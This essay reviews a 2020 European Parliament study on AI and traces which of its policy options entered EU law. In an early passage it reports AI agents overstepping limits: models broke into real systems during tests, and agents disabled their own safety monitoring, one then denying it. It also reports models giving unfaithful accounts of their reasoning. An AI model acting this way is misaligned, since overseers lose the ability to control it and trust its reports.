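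Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI models do more research, which adds to the total research effort and so produces better models. The loop speeds up on its own, leading to runaway development, only if every link is strong enough. Davidson now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he used to, but he has become only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could slow them down.

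Developers have also reported that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, have gone beyond their permitted limits. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real. In October, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

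These cases resemble the paperclip version of the story in that the agents pursued ordinary tasks past limits their developers thought were clear. They are not evidence that a machine had lasting aims of its own or that people could not stop it. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. OpenAI said its agents might simply have been too persistent, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Boucher's categorical statement about 2020 would need qualifying today.

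In *On optimism and pessimism*, Häggström (2024) separated doubts about making AI safe from doubts about people's ability to agree not to build dangerous AI. He thinks the second kind is more harmful because it can be self-fulfilling. A company or country that expects its rivals to press ahead has less reason to hold back. Boucher worried about how dramatic visions of AI affect public opinion, but they can also influence the people building the systems.

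### Over-reliance and explanation

Boucher's warnings about ordinary use have held up better than his account of what AI could not do. He described "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's advice over one's own judgement, and cited experiments in which people abandoned correct decisions because a system advised them wrongly. He also repeated his 2019 warning about people losing the skills they need to supervise these systems.

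Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues found signs of this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so something else may have contributed to the drop. Still, the doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months.

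Boucher's other lasting warning was that a neural network reaches a decision through millions of calculations, which engineers often cannot turn into reasons that a judge or a patient could follow. He put AI that could explain itself in the third wave. Language models now give fluent reasons for their answers, but the reasons can be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

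A model's invented account of how it did a sum is harmless, but models also give unreliable accounts when the real reason matters. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to test questions and examined cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may be even harder to follow. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

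Even a correct result can be hard to explain. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own computer checks of the proof finished without errors on 21 November. The next day he posted a 265-page draft guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. The draft still relied on thirteen intermediate claims that he had not yet proved in ordinary mathematical language.

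## Which of the study's policy options became EU law

Many of the measures Boucher listed in 2020 are now EU law, usually in a narrower form than he described. Companies must tell people when they are talking to a machine, and police may use live face recognition in public only in exceptional cases. But the main rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the EU has dropped the idea of strict liability for operators of risky AI. Few EU documents cite the study, so there is little evidence that it caused any of this.

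### Underuse and overuse

Boucher treats the problems of existing AI as a balance between underuse and overuse, as he had in 2019. The study adds that underuse can be accidental, resulting from bad investments or conditions such as Europe's fragmented digital markets, or deliberate, when people decide to hold AI back, for instance in courts or hospitals. Such a decision may be wise if it prevents mistakes and gives people time to develop the technology safely, but it may also rest on unjustified fears. He admits that even in hindsight it is hard to tell which decisions led to underuse and what was lost as a result.

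Overuse includes relying on AI too much, using it for tasks it does badly, and treating it as a quick fix for problems like inequality. Treating it as a quick fix may distract from the social changes needed.

One of these errors is easier to see than the other. Someone who loses a job offer because of a bad program can complain, but a patient never learns about a useful tool that nobody built. Boucher gives legislators no way to weigh the two errors against each other.

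### Four transparency problems

Boucher says people affected by AI lack information in four ways. One is that nobody can easily explain how a neural network reaches a decision.

Companies also hide things on purpose. A shop can estimate the most each customer would pay, set a high shelf price and send everyone a different discount. Customers see only their own price. Political campaigns can tailor messages in the same way, so no voter sees everything a candidate has promised.

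People may also not know whether they are dealing with a program or a person. Boucher also mentions that some firms advertise AI but secretly pay people to do the work. Lastly, the public does not get a full account of where AI development is expected to lead. Those who promote AI like to talk about health and avoid mentioning weapons and surveillance.

Better explanations of algorithms would help only with the first problem. Shoppers need to see what other people pay more than they need to understand the pricing program. Boucher therefore suggests public archives of price offers, advertisements and campaign messages. EU law requires some of this disclosure. The largest platforms must keep public archives of their advertisements. Online sellers must say when they have used automated decisions to personalise a price, but they do not have to reveal what other customers paid.

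### Why deleting ethnicity does not remove bias

Boucher argues that a trained system cannot be objective because it learns a "worldview" from past cases and applies it to new ones. If recruiters used to discriminate, a program trained on their choices will too. Deleting gender or ethnicity from the data does not solve this, because the program can use substitutes such as postcodes, schools or languages.

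Suppose recruiters hired 20 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 equally qualified applicants from group B. In group A, 80 applicants live in the north of the city and 20 in the south, while in group B those numbers are reversed. Of the 100 northerners, recruiters hired 16 from group A and 8 from group B, or 24 in all. Of the 100 southerners, they hired 4 from group A and 32 from group B, or 36 in all.

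A program given only addresses will learn to score northerners at 24% and southerners at 36%. The average score is then 26.4% for group A and 33.6% for group B. This gap is smaller than the original 20 points, but it remains even though the program has no data on ethnicity. If the program also had data on schools and languages, it could reproduce more of the gap.

Removing labels such as gender from data makes bias harder to find, because nobody can compare groups without knowing who belongs to which. Boucher makes this point about Google, which had removed gender labels from an image recognition service. The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

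The Act also requires training data to be as complete and free of errors as possible, according to the European Parliament's *Artificiële intelligentie* (2025), a Dutch-language page for the public. Boucher's argument shows why this is not enough, since a complete and accurate record of unfair hiring still reflects that unfairness. The lawmakers seem to have understood this, because they also require developers to examine the data for bias.

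Boucher's claim that algorithms are subjective is too broad. It fits a hiring program that learns from recruiters' opinions, but it fits less well when a program learns to recognise tumours from biopsy results, because doctors can check its answers against biopsies instead of earlier opinions. Such a program may still work badly for types of patients who are rare in the data, but people can measure that error.

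### More than 100 options and no prices

The options in Boucher's fourth chapter vary widely in scale. The policy options range from completing the EU's digital single market to a universal basic income. He also suggests that programmers add comments to their code (under technology) and that organisers avoid all-male panels (under society). He does not rank the options or estimate their costs.

This is reasonable because Boucher worked for a service that has to assist Members of every party, and whether to tax AI companies is a political decision. He also points out drawbacks, for example that an emergency stop button may come too late.

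But Boucher could have given more help without taking sides, by saying which options need a new EU law, who would pay, and which ones conflict. He lists encouraging investment in AI and deliberately slowing its development a few pages apart, without discussing how a government might do both. In a footnote, he mentions that the EU's guidelines for good lawmaking require a comparison of several options, including doing nothing, but his catalogue has no such comparison. It is useful for finding ideas a committee has overlooked, but not for choosing between them.

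Boucher sets out some general choices, such as whether to write laws specifically for AI or update laws that cover all technology. The EU has done both. The AI Act was written specifically for AI, while the new rules on defective products cover AI along with other products.

### Knowing when it is a machine

Boucher suggested a "right to know" whether a product or service comes from people or AI. Since August 2026 the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It also generally requires anyone who publishes a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. Boucher also raised the reverse case, in which hidden workers do what a company advertises as AI, but the Act does not cover it.

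Boucher listed watermarking AI output among "speculative" technical fixes, which were not possible with the AI of 2020. The AI Act now requires companies that provide generators of text, images, sound or video to mark the output in a way that machines can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. The Digital Omnibus gave companies whose generators were already on the market more time to comply.

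One way to watermark text is to use a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half at each word, and make the generator choose more often from one half. In a 200-word passage, an ordinary writer would use about 100 words from the chosen halves. If a checker with the key counts 140, the result is very unlikely to be chance. But rewriting the passage can weaken the watermark, and people who run a model on their own computers may be able to switch it off. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

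### Rules graded by risk

Boucher described setting stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, an approach that the Commission was already considering in its white paper. Under this approach, remote identification of faces and AI in recruitment might always count as high-risk. Both are now on the AI Act's high-risk list, along with uses in areas such as education, credit and policing. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical records and make human supervision possible. Some recruitment tools are exempt from these duties because they do only a narrow preparatory task, but any tool that profiles people must meet them.

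These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The Digital Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had argued that companies could not prepare properly while the technical standards were late.

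In Boucher's terms, the delay reduces the risk of underuse, since companies are less likely to abandon useful products over unclear rules, but it also leaves people with less protection against overuse. For example, the high-risk rules on recruitment software will not protect job applicants until more than seven years after his study was published.

### Face recognition and emotion reading

Boucher's options included temporary bans on face recognition in public places, which were under discussion before the white paper came out. As a reason for caution, he wrote that a mass screening tool that is 99.99% accurate would still produce "dozens of false positives per day".

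Suppose 300,000 people pass the cameras each day and the tool wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000, producing about 30 false alarms. If ten wanted people also pass and the tool catches them all, 30 of the 40 alarms are wrong. If only one wanted person passes, 30 of the 31 alarms are wrong. The tool is equally accurate in both cases, but a larger share of its alarms are wrong when wanted people are rarer.

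Thirty false alarms may be manageable if officers check each one carefully before stopping anybody. But Boucher notes that face recognition tends to work best for white men, so other people may be wrongly flagged more often than average.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a complete ban on live face recognition in public places, but national governments wanted exceptions. The AI Act bans police from using it except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or other imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in serious crimes. In these cases they normally need permission in advance from a court or an independent authority. The ban has applied since February 2025. It does not cover searches of recorded footage, which the Act classifies as high-risk.

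Boucher argued that emotion reading has no sound scientific basis, because nobody can reliably tell what people feel from standard facial cues without knowing the context. If he is right, the technology is no more reliable in a shop than in an office, but the Act bans it only in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. That limit makes more sense as a way to protect employees and pupils, who cannot easily refuse, than as a response to weak science. Elsewhere, the Act generally requires users of such systems to inform the people whose emotions they analyse.

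Lawmakers went further than Boucher on one kind of deepfake. He doubted that bans would work once a tool was widely available, and used deepfakes as his example. The Digital Omnibus added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

### Who pays for damage

Victims of faulty AI may struggle to prove that anyone was careless. Boucher took most of his answers to this problem from a report that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. One answer is strict liability, which makes the operator of a high-risk system pay for any damage it causes, even if the operator did nothing wrong. Another is compulsory insurance, like that for cars, which ensures there is money to pay victims.

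The Parliament supported both ideas in a resolution of 20 October 2020. It wanted operators of high-risk systems to pay up to €2 million for death or injury and up to €1 million for property damage. The European Parliament's *AI rules* (2020) quotes Axel Voss, the German conservative who drafted the text, as saying, "We're not pushing for revolution".

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a weaker approach, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped victims obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that an operator's or developer's fault had caused the harm, but it included neither strict liability nor compulsory insurance. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

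A revised Product Liability Directive became law. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defects without proof of fault, including defects that arise later from updates under their control. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of private data. All these provisions resemble options in Boucher's list.

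The main difference between the Parliament's plan and the current law is who pays. Suppose a hospital's AI tool misses a tumour. Under the Parliament's plan, if the tool counted as high-risk, the patient could have claimed from the hospital, as its operator, without proving fault. Now the patient can claim from the manufacturer, but generally has to prove that the tool was defective. Courts may presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. If the tool was sound and the hospital used it carelessly, the patient has to rely on national law.

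### An agency or an office

By the time Boucher wrote, the Parliament had twice called for an EU agency for AI or algorithms, and the Commission had answered that existing bodies were enough. He thought an agency would become more attractive if the EU adopted audits, public registers and a high-risk category, because someone would have to administer them.

Support for an agency weakened in the Parliament too. Ibán García del Blanco proposed one in his draft law on AI ethics, but the committee's final text, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), asks the Commission to find "an appropriate solution" for coordination.

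The European Commission created the AI Office in 2024 as part of its own administration. The Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the other rules. Boucher was right that new tasks would call for a new body, but the EU did not give it the independence of an agency.

### Other matches and gaps

Several more of Boucher's options have close counterparts in EU law.

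| Option in the study | What EU law now provides |
|---|---|
| Test spaces, or "sandboxes" | Each member state has to set up at least one, alone or with others, where companies can test AI under supervision |
| Public registers | An EU database will list most high-risk systems, but police and migration entries will not be public |
| Activity logs | High-risk systems will have to record events automatically |
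| Stop mechanisms | Human supervisors of high-risk systems will need a way to interrupt them safely |
| Protection of platform workers | A separate directive helps workers to claim employee status and requires a person to take decisions such as dismissal; member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt it |

Other options did not become EU law, including a tax on value created by AI, a share of the profits for people whose data trained a system, and a compulsory "Hippocratic Oath" for developers.

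The EU has also not adopted Boucher's option of deliberately slowing AI development, which might have limited research to small advances so that experts and the public could assess each one. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, claiming that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders was an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

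The rules on general-purpose models are the largest part of the AI Act without a counterpart in the study. These models do not fit a scheme that grades risk by use and sector. Since August 2025, their developers have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

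The Act presumes that a model belongs in this top group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the leading language model when Boucher published, with about 3 × 10²³, roughly a thirtieth of that. The Commission did not foresee the problem either. Its April 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added during the negotiations.

### Who cited the study

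Similarities between the study's options and EU law are weak evidence that the study influenced lawmakers, because Boucher collected many of the options from the white paper, the Commission's expert groups and earlier resolutions. Lawmakers could read the same sources. García del Blanco's ethics report of October 2020 lists five other STOA publications among its sources, but not Boucher's study.

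The study's influence is clearer in the Parliament's public information pages. The Dutch page on the opportunities and dangers of AI, updated in April 2025, lists the study first under further reading. It also discusses the underuse and overuse of AI, and explains "mathwashing", the false impression of precision that numbers can give, in almost the same words as Boucher.

The special committee on AI also used the study. Voss, who also drafted its final report, cited Boucher in the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021). He used two of Boucher's phrases when he called AI an "umbrella term" for technologies that often have "little more in common" than a few general features. Voss also described symbolic AI and machine learning as the first and second waves of AI, and separated them from "speculative" AI.

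The committee kept its citation of the study in the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022), which cites 26 studies from the Parliament's own departments. The Parliament adopted the resolution in May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to its online summary of the same title.

Voss borrowed Boucher's account of the technology but ignored his advice about metaphors. His draft described a "race for AI leadership" and warned that the EU could become a "digital colony" of China, the United States and other states. In the final report, the committee replaced the first phrase with "global contest" and the second with a warning about having to follow other countries' rules.
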